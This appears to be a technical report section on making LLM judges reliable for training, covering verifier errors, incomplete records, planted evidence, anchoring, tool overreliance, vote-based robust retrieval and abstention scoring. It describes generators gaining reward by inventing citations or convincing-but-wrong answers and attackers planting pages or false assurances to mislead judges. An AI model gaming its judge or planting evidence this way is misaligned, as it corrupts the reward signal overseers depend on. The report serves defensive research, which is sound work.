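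When Wikipedia replaced the web as the source of evidence, precision (the share of claims with support) fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%. The biographies were the same, so either the Wikipedia articles lacked the support or the verifier failed to find it. The verifier received each article in 25-word pieces, which may have caused it to miss some support.

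The ranking also changed: two of the trained models scored below the untrained one with web search and above it with Wikipedia, though only one of those leads was statistically significant. Switching the source changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did. Comparisons of two models under the "silence fails" convention should therefore use the same source for both, and even then the result may hold only for that source.

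To check the verifier, two of the study's researchers also labelled whether the retrieved web evidence supported each of 300 claims, working independently and without seeing the verifier's labels. They agreed on 78% of the claims, so the task is hard for people too. Where they agreed, the verifier was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

The second figure means that the search results supported 35% of the rejected claims and the verifier missed the support. The annotators judged only from the evidence and counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it. Rejected claims that were true but that the search never covered are therefore in addition to the 35%.

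If the same rates held for all of the untrained model's biography claims, its precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the audit deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims, mixed several models and left out claims on which the annotators disagreed. But 35% is clearly too low, and Amatya and colleagues also conclude that VeriScore is more likely to underestimate precision than to overestimate it.

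If a judge's acceptances are reliable but its rejections are not, only the rejections need a second check. The developer can have the judge label each rejected claim "contradicted" or "not found", then repeat the search for the "not found" claims or give the same pages to a stronger model. Separate labels also let the developer later change how "not found" claims are scored without grading everything again.

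### Judging with no evidence at all

A judge given neither a reference answer nor documents has nothing to check claims against, and it tends to be generous. In experiments in three languages, Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found that judges without a reference often credited wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings, though the typical figure was lower. On a subset with human labels, the changed decisions generally matched those labels.

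Ratings on a scale show the same tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts one at a time, and the ratings bunched near the top because most answers look good on their own. A developer who never decides how to score claims on which the evidence is silent may therefore end up with something close to "silence passes", but without the search for contradictions that Chen and colleagues included.

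*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much different kinds of help improve a judge's accuracy. On 500 pairs, the judge's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage comes from matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

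A reference can also lack the information needed to check a claim. In the same paper, a judge looking for errors in 310 summaries marked more correct sentences as wrong when it was given a reference summary. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, so it may not be real. A plausible explanation is that any summary omits most of the original, so a judge that treats the reference as complete will mark true sentences about the omitted material as wrong. A developer who grades long answers against short references should check for this error in particular.

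Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge that has none. The share of verdicts that change when references are added shows how lenient the judge is on that kind of question. The test only works if the judge uses the reference it receives, and Lee and colleagues found that some judges don't.

### What judges do with a record that has gaps

Missing information is harder to notice in an official record, because software often returns a definite answer even when an entry is missing. If nobody has entered Novak's victory in the election authority's register, a lookup returns "Olsen, in office", and the judge cannot tell from that result that an entry is missing.

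*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with internet standards. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs, and an official index records which RFC replaced which. The researchers drew 48 replacements from the index. Each question asked which document specified a given subject on a given date, and the answer cited one document. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, without the sentences that stated the replacement. It could therefore work out from the texts that the old document was obsolete, whether or not the record listed the change.

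Each replacement produced one wrong answer, which cited the old document after its replacement. Shah and colleagues matched it with three correct ones:

- an answer citing the new document
- an answer citing the old document on a date before the new one existed
- an answer citing a different old document, which a newer one had updated without replacing

The correct answers reveal which judges flag anything old. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of the 48 wrong answers, but it also flagged 43 of 48 answers that were correct on their date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false flags to 5.

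Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that the cited document had been replaced. This rule matters mostly for correct answers. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro found some fault with 22 of the 48 answers that cited the new document, but it never claimed that the document was out of date.

With a complete record, the four judges in the main test caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. That proves little about the judges, because a program that only looks up the record catches all 48. The record did help with documents that were updated but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of them when it had only the texts and none when it also had the record.

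Shah and colleagues then deleted half the links at random, so the record showed 24 of the replaced documents as "in force". These are the errors each judge caught among those 24, with the record worded in four ways:

| Judge | Texts alone | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
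| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Adding the "in force" line made every judge worse and helped none of them catch an error they had missed before. Nearly all the misses were passes with no comment. Gemini's 23 verdicts gave no hint that the documents pointed the other way. When the researchers deleted a different random half, Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0.

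The third column shows that a true statement can also mislead the judges. "No replacement recorded" is true, but the judges did little better with it than with "in force", and none of the gains was statistically significant. They treated the lack of an entry almost as proof that the document was current.

The odds rule gives a much smaller effect. A record that lacks half of all replacements has no entry for 50% of the documents that were replaced and 100% of those that weren't, so a missing entry halves the odds of replacement. A judge that put the probability of replacement at 90% from the texts should lower it only to 82%. However, nothing in the first two versions of the prompt suggested that the record had gaps, and Shah and colleagues accept that trusting an official lookup is defensible under those conditions.

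### Did the warning make the judges weigh the record?

Calling the record an unverified note, or warning that it was incomplete, restored most of the lost catches for three of the judges. The improvement was statistically significant for Gemini and GPT-5.5, while Gemma improved very little. Claude regained about as many catches as it had lost, but it had lost only eight, too few for the improvement to be significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

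The false alarms came back too. These are the documents, out of 48, that each judge wrongly flagged as replaced when a newer one had only updated them:

| Judge | Texts alone | Record, "in force" | Unverified note | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the note and the warning made these judges switch sources, from the record to the texts, without weighing one against the other. They argue that the record was correct about all these documents, so a judge that weighed both would have had no reason to flag more of them. This argument goes slightly too far, because the judge can't tell which entries are correct, and if it trusts the record less, some false alarms should return.

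The false alarms returned completely, which does suggest a switch. Under the odds rule, a record with half its links missing still carries some weight. It lowers a confident finding from 90% to 82% and a hunch from 60% to 43%. A judge that weighed the record would therefore keep most of its catches and drop its weaker false alarms. With the warning, however, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had exactly as many false alarms as they did without any record. The numbers are small, and a judge that was equally sure about every document would show the same pattern, so a switch is only a likely explanation.

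### A way to report the conflict

Perhaps the judges detected the disagreement but had no way to report it. The prompt gave them a fixed list of reasons for a finding, none of which covered a record that conflicts with the documents. Shah and colleagues added a reason for such conflicts after they had the main results.

Gemini used the new code on 14 of the 24 gaps, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none. Gemini could therefore report a conflict in many of the cases it had silently passed, once the format allowed it. The missing code explains little about the other judges' silent passes.

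Reporting a conflict also doesn't resolve it, and Gemini still identified none of the 24 documents as replaced. But the judges almost never used the code on correct answers, only once each for Gemini and Gemma, so it is useful for selecting answers for a person to check, at least with Gemini. The flag for disputed references depends on the same ability, so a developer should test it on the specific judge before using it.

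### How far these results carry

The two random deletions overlap, so the main finding rests on 36 different replacements. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude answered each prompt once. The researchers tested only one wording each of the note, the warning and the conflict code, and only on the first deletion. Thirty-six cases are enough to show that the record suppressed catches, because every change went in the same direction, but too few to rank the judges. In the pilot, which used a different set of gaps, Claude kept 10 of its 11 catches.

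RFCs are also unusually easy to compare. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new titles were nearly identical, and the judges seem to have used that resemblance as a clue. In the 15 pairs whose titles differed, Claude caught 7 from the texts alone and Gemma caught 2. An amendment to a contract may look nothing like the contract, so a judge that reads only the texts could do much worse on contracts.

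Real gaps aren't random either. Registers tend to lack the newest changes, which a judge's stored knowledge is also most likely to lack.

### Keep the lookup out of the prompt

Shah and colleagues' counts suggest a simple alternative to a warning. Ordinary code looks up the record, the judge reads only the texts, and the system flags a citation if either finds a replacement. The lookup catches the 24 errors whose links survived, and the judge adds the gaps that it caught from the texts alone. The totals follow directly from the published results:

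| Judge | Errors caught of 48, incomplete record in the prompt | With the warning added | Separate lookup and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 46 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 47 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33 | 41 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 29 | 37 |

Separation works about as well as the warning for the three judges that followed the warning, and clearly better for Gemma, which didn't. But separation keeps all the false alarms that the judge raises from the texts alone. The code can remove some of them by counting a missing entry as weak evidence against replacement, with a weight that depends on how complete the record is.

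Completeness is easy to estimate if another source lists some of the changes. For the mayors, the developer can take a hundred recent changes of office from news reports and count how many the register contains. Suppose it has 70% of them after two months and 99% after a year. Suppose also that other evidence makes it 80% probable that Novak has replaced Olsen. That probability falls to 55% if the register doesn't show the change two months after the election, and to 4% if it still doesn't show it after a year.

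## Guard the judge against planted evidence

This report has so far treated the page that names Pereira as an honest mistake, but somebody may have published it for a judge to find. An honest source, even a poor one, is more likely to say that Pereira is mayor if he is than if he isn't. Someone who plants a page will make the claim whether or not it is true, so the publisher's past accuracy reveals little about that page.

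### Who places the text

An outsider who wants to plant evidence has to publish a page and get it into the search results. Most outsiders are probably trying to reach the people who read a model's answers, and they can't see whether their page changed a reward during training.

The generator can plant evidence much more easily, because the judge reads every answer it writes. An answer can quote a newspaper or cite a court ruling that doesn't exist. The judge may then give the answer a higher score because it includes references, even if they are irrelevant or invented. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) calls this error authority bias.

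This route matters most in training, because the reward reinforces whatever persuades the judge, even if the generator has no intent to deceive. Suppose one of eight answers names Pereira and adds an invented quotation from the election authority, and the judge accepts only that one. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight with scores of 0 or 1. A run as long as R1-Zero's produces about 5.3 million answers, and each one tests what the judge will accept, so the generator gets more attempts and quicker feedback than any outsider.

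In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward and no reference answers. The judge passed 72% of answers before training and 94% after, but the share that were correct stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers from this training. Zhou had suppressed the models' reasoning, which left many wrong answers that could mislead the judge, and a more accurate generator would produce fewer of them.

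The evidence on citations is less direct. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked models at several stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 points more in models after post-training (the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and please raters) than in base models. A simple scorer based only on visible features of the citations gave the post-trained models' answers higher scores 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. Naboulsi's answer to the title's question is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never varied the reward and the models may have just been following the instruction to cite.

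An upstream tool can pass on something false without anyone meaning to deceive. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) tested a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose search tools worked correctly but whose printed output left out details such as the cap on the number of results. In one test, verifiers accepted incorrect answers 90 times out of 90. When the output included the missing details, they rejected them 90 times out of 90. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) gave automated auditors work that contained no defect. The auditors never blamed an innocent party unless an earlier agent had raised a false alarm. When one had, they did so in 34% of cases with GPT-4.1 Mini and 63% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

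### How much to discount a passage

A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of what it asserts by 9. Let π be the probability that somebody planted the passage to say what it says. A planted passage makes its assertion whether or not it is true, so for a source with reliability r

factor = (π + (1 − π) × r) / (π + (1 − π) × (1 − r))

With r at 90% and π at 10%, this is 0.91 / 0.19, or 4.8. At 30% it is 0.93 / 0.37, or 2.5. The table applies the discount to a judge that was 95% sure of Olsen before a passage contradicted it:

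| Chance that the passage is planted | Factor, source right 90% | Belief in Olsen afterwards | Factor, source right 99% | Belief in Olsen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 68% | 99 | 16% |
| 1% | 8.3 | 70% | 50 | 28% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 80% | 9.1 | 68% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 88% | 3.2 | 85% |

The factor can never exceed 1/π, so the most reliable sources lose the most weight. With a 10% chance of planting, a source that is right 99% of the time counts about as much as one that is right 90% of the time with no chance of planting.

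More pages don't raise this ceiling if one person could have planted them all. Two agreeing pages from 90% reliable sources multiply the odds that their claim is true by about 23 if each page has a separate 10% chance of being planted. They multiply the odds by only 7.6 if there is instead a 10% chance that the same person planted both.

The developer has to estimate π from who can write to the source and who would gain from the claim, perhaps also by manually checking some retrieved pages. It should be close to zero for the election authority's own site and much higher for an open forum. For an unchecked quotation in the generator's answer, the safe assumption is a π of 100%, which makes the factor 1, so the quotation doesn't count as evidence.

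### How easily models follow planted text

Showing a judge an earlier score can shift its own score, even if the earlier score is random. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight models then graded lower on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points.

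They also tested GPT-4.1 on human-labelled messages from a commercial compliance system. On messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time without seeing the classifier's label and 11.3% of the time with it. When shown a false label, GPT-4.1 mislabelled 10% of the messages it had labelled correctly on its own.

In training, shifting the scores of all answers to a question by the same amount does no harm unless a pass mark converts the scores to 0 and 1. An unequal shift, which happens when only some of the answers come with an earlier score, does harm.

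False assurances can mislead a model more than false alarms do. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, one version flawed and one repaired. The models also received notes from an analysis tool, some of which the researchers had falsified. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by 11 points for one DeepSeek model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven models in a follow-up. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations.

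Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm makes the model look for the missing check, whereas an assurance makes it stop looking. The models could often spot the false assurances. When asked about each claim separately, the DeepSeek model refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms.

But judges don't always resist false alarms. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could use tools to inspect an AI agent's finished work. They added one sentence saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had otherwise got right, and on four of five datasets a false claim of failure did more harm than a false claim of success. Liu and Gao's false alarms were probably easier to resist because they named a particular line that the model could check, while the expert's verdict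 covered the whole task.

Agents that use tools are at least as easy to mislead. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models. The last column covers only the questions that a model answered correctly without the tool:

| Tool | Gave the false answer | Gave it despite knowing the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
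| A second model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Some of this trust is reasonable, particularly for recent facts, because the altered search results kept giving the same false answer. It is harder to defend when the question is which animal first orbited the Earth. All 14 models named Laika unaided, but several switched to Albert II after a search. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted the false search answer about half the time. In the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false result warned the user about it.

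Law gives the largest drop. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one European Union legal act affects another, and also used an existing set of medical questions. Models answered from memory, with accurate texts, and with texts altered to mislead. The prompt allowed them to disregard texts that seemed misleading. With four options in the legal test, guessing would score 25%:

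| Model and subject | From memory | Accurate texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, law | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, law | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, medicine | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority, but their evidence comes mostly from comparing different model families. Within a family, size made little difference. GPT-OSS scored 13.7% with 20 billion parameters and 13.4% with 120 billion, and the larger of two Qwen models resisted slightly better.

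### Let the judge find its own evidence

The simplest protection against evidence planted by the generator is for the judge to ignore the generator's citations until it has found each source and confirmed that the source supports the claim in the answer. The judge should search using the words of the question, because searching for a name from the answer, such as "Mayor Pereira", tends to return pages about that person even if the answer is wrong.

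Even a genuine citation is weak evidence, because the generator chose it. Suppose ten independent pages discuss a yes-or-no claim and each is right 90% of the time. If the claim is false, there is still a 65% chance that at least one page supports it. If the generator can pick which page to cite, finding a supporting one therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only about 1.5. The judge should weigh what its own search returns, including the pages that the answer left out.

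Checking citations takes extra searches, and the checker can fail. Naboulsi's judge looked up citations on the live web, but its searches became less reliable during the study, so it failed to confirm that some real works existed. In training, such errors would penalize a model for citing real works.

A judge can also find good evidence and still give the wrong verdict. When the false expert review misled the two Claude judges that Brown and colleagues tested, they had usually investigated and reached the right conclusion before deferring to the expert (67% of harmful reversals for one judge and 75% for the other). The false review had about half as much effect when it appeared in the record of the agent's work, where a generator could write it, as when it appeared in the instructions. Developers should therefore be especially careful about what upstream tools add to the prompt.

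The most direct protection is not to show the judge earlier scores and labels, as Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend. If a first check that takes little compute is useful, code can use its result to decide which answers to examine more closely, without showing the result to the judge.

When tool output has to stay because the judge needs it, a separate call can check each claim before the judge sees it. Liu and Gao did this and listed the refuted claims beside the confirmed ones. On 300 new pairs, the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and its accuracy did not fall when the assurances were true. A second model gained six points, which could have been chance. The method doubles the number of calls. Rewording the prompt avoids the extra calls but is less dependable. The best wording gained 18 points on the functions used to choose it but only eight on new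 ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

### Freeze the collection

A developer can save a collection of pages before training and let the judge search only those pages. Nobody can add a page to the collection later, and the judge checks every answer to the same question against the same evidence. If somebody finds a planted page, the developer can remove it and grade the affected answers again.

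The drawback of a saved collection is that it goes out of date. One saved before the mayoral election supports Olsen, however carefully the developer screened it. A page that somebody planted before the cut-off also stays in the collection for the whole run. Shah and colleagues cite work in which outdated documents overturned a model's correct answers. Each page therefore needs a date, and the collection needs regular updates. Between updates, the developer should leave out questions whose answers may have changed. Someone also has to inspect the new pages at each update, since that is when planted pages can enter the collection.

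### Judge each passage alone, then vote

If the judge reads each passage in a separate call and code counts the verdicts, a planted passage can affect only one vote, even if it contains instructions to the judge. Suppose ten passages all support Novak. If somebody replaces four of them with passages that support Pereira, Novak still wins six to four. Replacing five would tie the vote, and replacing six would flip it.

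*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a guarantee. If somebody plants k passages, the leading answer is safe when its lead among the untouched passages is greater than k. With four planted passages, Novak leads by six among the rest, so the guarantee holds. With five, the lead is only five, so the guarantee fails.

Genuine passages rarely agree so well. Suppose six name Novak, one names Pereira by mistake and three don't mention the mayor. An attacker who replaces three of the Novak passages with ones naming Pereira flips the result, because Pereira then leads four to three.

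Xiang and colleagues' system, RobustRAG, answers a question separately from each group of passages, then combines the answers. Because the same answer can be worded differently, one version counts keywords instead of whole answers. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly with no planted passages, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a limited number of planted passages contained. Most of their tests allowed one planted passage in ten. The known attacks they tried succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

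The 38% is much lower than the 71% because a proof has to cover the worst possible attack, including attacks that nobody has invented. The proof also covers only planted text, so it doesn't protect the judge when most of the passages that nobody planted are wrong. For weeks after the election, most pages about the city may still name Olsen.

Isolation also makes it harder to use facts spread over several passages. If one page says that the deputy took over in May and another names the deputy, neither page alone shows who is mayor. Larger groups help but leave fewer votes. Ten passages in pairs give five votes, and three planted passages in different pairs can swing three of them, a majority. *PRA-RAG* (2026) replaces the vote with a geometric method that looks for the region where most combinations of passages lie, so it too works only if planted text is a minority.

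An outsider who owns six websites can cast six votes, so the code should count one vote per owner instead of one per page when it can identify the owners. If it also weights sources by reliability, the guarantee has to account for those weights, because control of one heavily weighted source may be enough to change the verdict.

### Labels and warnings

Telling the model where a passage came from takes almost no effort, but it does little to stop the model from adopting false answers. In a further test with six models, Yang and colleagues labelled altered search results with a source and told the models to take the label into account. The models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time without a label, 72.2% with the label "Reuters", 72.0% with "Reddit", and 70.3% with a label indicating low reliability.

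Labels can also introduce errors. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that judges favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as another person's, and both over answers labelled as a language model's. A generator can also write a fake label into its answer. It is safer for the retrieval code to record each passage's source and use it to set r and π, so the judge never has to interpret a label.

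Warnings give mixed results. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier evaluations, false labels no longer lowered its overall accuracy on the compliance messages. On the one summary they used to test the warning with numerical scores, the warning didn't reduce the scores' effect, and asking for step-by-step analysis increased it.

### Why the judge can't distrust everything

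Planted pages could not fool a judge that ignored all evidence, but that judge would grade from stored knowledge alone and mark every correct "Novak" wrong. Milder distrust can also reduce accuracy. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with what they already knew, adoption of false answers fell from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling models to check conflicting results with further searches lowered adoption only to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy. Liu and Gao found that removing all assurances from the tool's notes lowered the detection of flaws by 10 points when the notes were true.

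The figures from Molfetta and colleagues show how common planted evidence would have to be before a judge did better by ignoring retrieved texts. Compared with answering from memory, accurate texts raised Gemini's accuracy on legal questions by 27 points, and altered texts lowered it by 56.5. Using the texts is therefore better on average unless more than about 32% of them are altered. On medical questions, accurate texts raised accuracy by only 2.8 points and altered texts lowered it by 68.1, so the threshold is about 4%.

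The same calculation works for the mayors. If a third of the judge's stored names are out of date and honest pages are right 90% of the time, the judge will be right more often by following a page than by ignoring it, as long as false planted pages make up less than about 26% of the results.

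## Let the judge abstain, and decide what an abstention earns

A judge that can neither safely follow a retrieved page nor safely ignore it can decline to give a verdict. The developer has to decide how sure the judge must be to give one, and how the training algorithm should treat an answer without a verdict.

### How sure the judge has to be

The usual rule is Chow's rule, from 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and c for an abstention. If the judge's confidence in its verdict is p, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the judge should abstain when 1 − p is greater than c. If c is 0.2, the judge needs to be at least 80% sure to give a verdict. In the earlier example, a contradicting page lowered the judge's confidence in Olsen from 95% to 68%. A verdict for Olsen would now carry an expected penalty of 0.32, so the judge should abstain.

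Setting c at 0.2 makes five abstentions as bad as one error. At 0.5 or above, a judge that answers yes or no never abstains, because it is always at least 50% sure of one answer. The judge doesn't need to know its exact confidence. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once the probability is known to exceed 80%, it makes no difference whether it is 88% or 96%.

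The rule goes wrong if the judge applies it to each answer separately. With only the false web page as evidence, the odds rule gave Pereira 69%, Olsen 23% and everybody else 8%. The judge would abstain on "Pereira" and "Olsen", but it would be at least 92% sure that "Novak", the correct answer, is wrong and would score it 0. In the group of eight from the first section, the five correct answers would score 0 and the three wrong ones would have no verdict. If an abstention earned half a point, each "Novak" would get an advantage of −0.77 and each wrong name +1.29. The developer should therefore apply the threshold to the question, so that the judge abstains on every answer if no name reaches 80%.

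### Thresholds set from measured errors

Chow's rule needs accurate confidence estimates, which judges rarely have. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold from measured errors instead. Its judges chose the better of two answers, and a verdict counted as right if it matched the human preference. The developer sets a target, such as 90% agreement, and collects human labels for about 500 pairs. The method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and lowers it step by step while the error rate stays safely within the target.

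"Safely" means after allowing for the size of the sample. Suppose 200 verdicts pass a threshold and 12 of them are wrong. The measured error rate is 6%, but with 200 cases we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 9.5%. The threshold is acceptable if the target error rate is 10%, but not if it is 8%.

A judge with a better confidence estimate can abstain less often. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of human preferences, and averaged the results. When each prompt used a different person's examples, this cut GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy on one set of chatbot answers from 21.7 to 9.5 points.

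They also arranged the judges in a cascade, in which a small model passes a pair on to a stronger one when it isn't confident enough. On real chatbot conversations with a target of 80% agreement, the cascade gave verdicts on 79.1% of pairs, and the two cheaper models decided 88.1% of those. GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every pair. Whether the cascade saves money depends on the settings. With five prompts per judge and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair.

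People agreed on 90.2% of the pairs that the cascade judged and 81.5% of those it abstained on, so it tended to abstain where people were more likely to disagree. That is sensible for matters of taste, but on a matter of fact, the annotators might all remember Olsen, and their agreement wouldn't show that Olsen is the right answer.

Three other papers extend this approach. *SCOPE* (2026) estimates uncertainty by judging each pair in both orders, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives each rating an interval whose width measures the judge's uncertainty, and *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two options.

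Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, applied it to facts. The judge first grades an answer from memory. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and grades again. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. With a target of at most 20% errors, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge gave verdicts on 7% of NQ-Open questions from memory alone and on 82% when it could search. With a target of 5%, it gave almost no verdicts.

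Badshah and colleagues chose the two thresholds by trying many pairs on the same data. Strictly, the guarantee holds only after correcting for those repeated tries, which cuts the 82% to 5%. They think the true figure is much closer to 82%, and the measured errors did stay within the target. The search results also helped less than the paper's text suggests. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the judge gave verdicts on 5% of answers when working from memory, 74% with search, and 57% when the second prompt contained no search results.

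### Do judges abstain when belief and evidence conflict?

Badshah and colleagues come close to testing this. Searching made the judge less certain on 14% to 29% of questions, partly because sources disagreed. If the doubt remains, the system abstains. But they did not separate out the conflicts, and the second prompt told the judge to follow the search results. The judge also never searches when it is confident, so if it were sure the answer was Olsen, it would reject "Novak" without searching.

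Another approach is to check whether the evidence is good enough to settle the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified 93% of 115 difficult examples. A page naming Pereira and a register naming Novak are together insufficient because they contradict each other, so the judge would abstain. The Pereira page alone is sufficient even if Pereira is the wrong answer, because the definition only requires the answer to be plausible.

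Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would also discard correct answers, since the models Joren and colleagues tested answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Combining the sufficiency label with the model's confidence raised accuracy on the questions answered by up to 10 points over confidence alone. The models abstained less often when given context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them.

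*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models that were instructed to abstain if their passages lacked the answer. They almost never answered when the answer was missing, but when one passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 14% to 74% of the time, depending on the model and the questions. Setiawan then had the models answer from memory as well and abstain if the two answers differed. This cut the average rate of answering with a misleading passage from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also cut the rate with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%.

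This comes closest to testing abstention under knowledge conflict, but the models were answering questions, not judging. They had also learned the right answer to only 12% of the questions with altered passages, so in most cases there was no correct learned answer for the passage to contradict.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that judges under-use verdicts such as "not enough information" even when their instructions allow them. Shah and colleagues offered four judges a conflict code, and three of them under-used it too. Greater ability may not help much. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash found the cause in 84% of accident and fault investigations, but it declared a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined.

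None of these studies isolates the case where a judge's own belief contradicts its evidence. A developer can test that case by adding "cannot tell" to the verdicts in the swap test. Having code apply the threshold to the probability from the odds rule is safer still.

### What an abstention pays

The studies of selective judging above stop at the abstention, but a training run needs a number for every answer it uses. Suppose the judge accepts the first and fourth of four answers, rejects the second and abstains on the third. This can happen even with a threshold for the whole question, for instance when one long answer adds a claim that the judge can't settle. The group-relative advantages depend on how the developer scores the abstention:

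| Score for the abstention | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| None (answer left out) | +0.71 | −1.41 | none | +0.71 |

If an abstention scores 0, a true statement about last week's election that the judge can't confirm scores the same as a false one. This rewards the generator for sticking to claims the judge can easily confirm. Scoring an abstention as 1 rewards the generator for getting past the judge by any means, because an answer too vague or obscure to check scores as high as a correct one.

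Giving a doubtful answer a score of 0.5 rewards it on hard questions and punishes it on easy ones, because the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group. If the judge rejects the other three answers, the doubtful one gets +1.73, as much as if it had been the only correct answer. If the judge accepts the other three, it gets −1.73, the same as if it had been the only wrong one.

The calculated probability is a better score if the developer has reason to trust it. An answer that is 68% likely to be right would get +0.02 in the group above. It would still get +1.73 among three rejected answers, but that reward makes sense because it is probably the only right answer.

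Leaving out an answer on which the judge abstains gives the generator no incentive to cause or avoid abstentions. The developer has to remove the answer from the group before the algorithm calculates the average. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a related precaution for generators that say "I don't know", which is to add the reward for abstaining after the group calculation so that it can't shift the other answers' advantages. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies to an answer whose advantage is zero, so the developer should also remove the answer from the update altogether.

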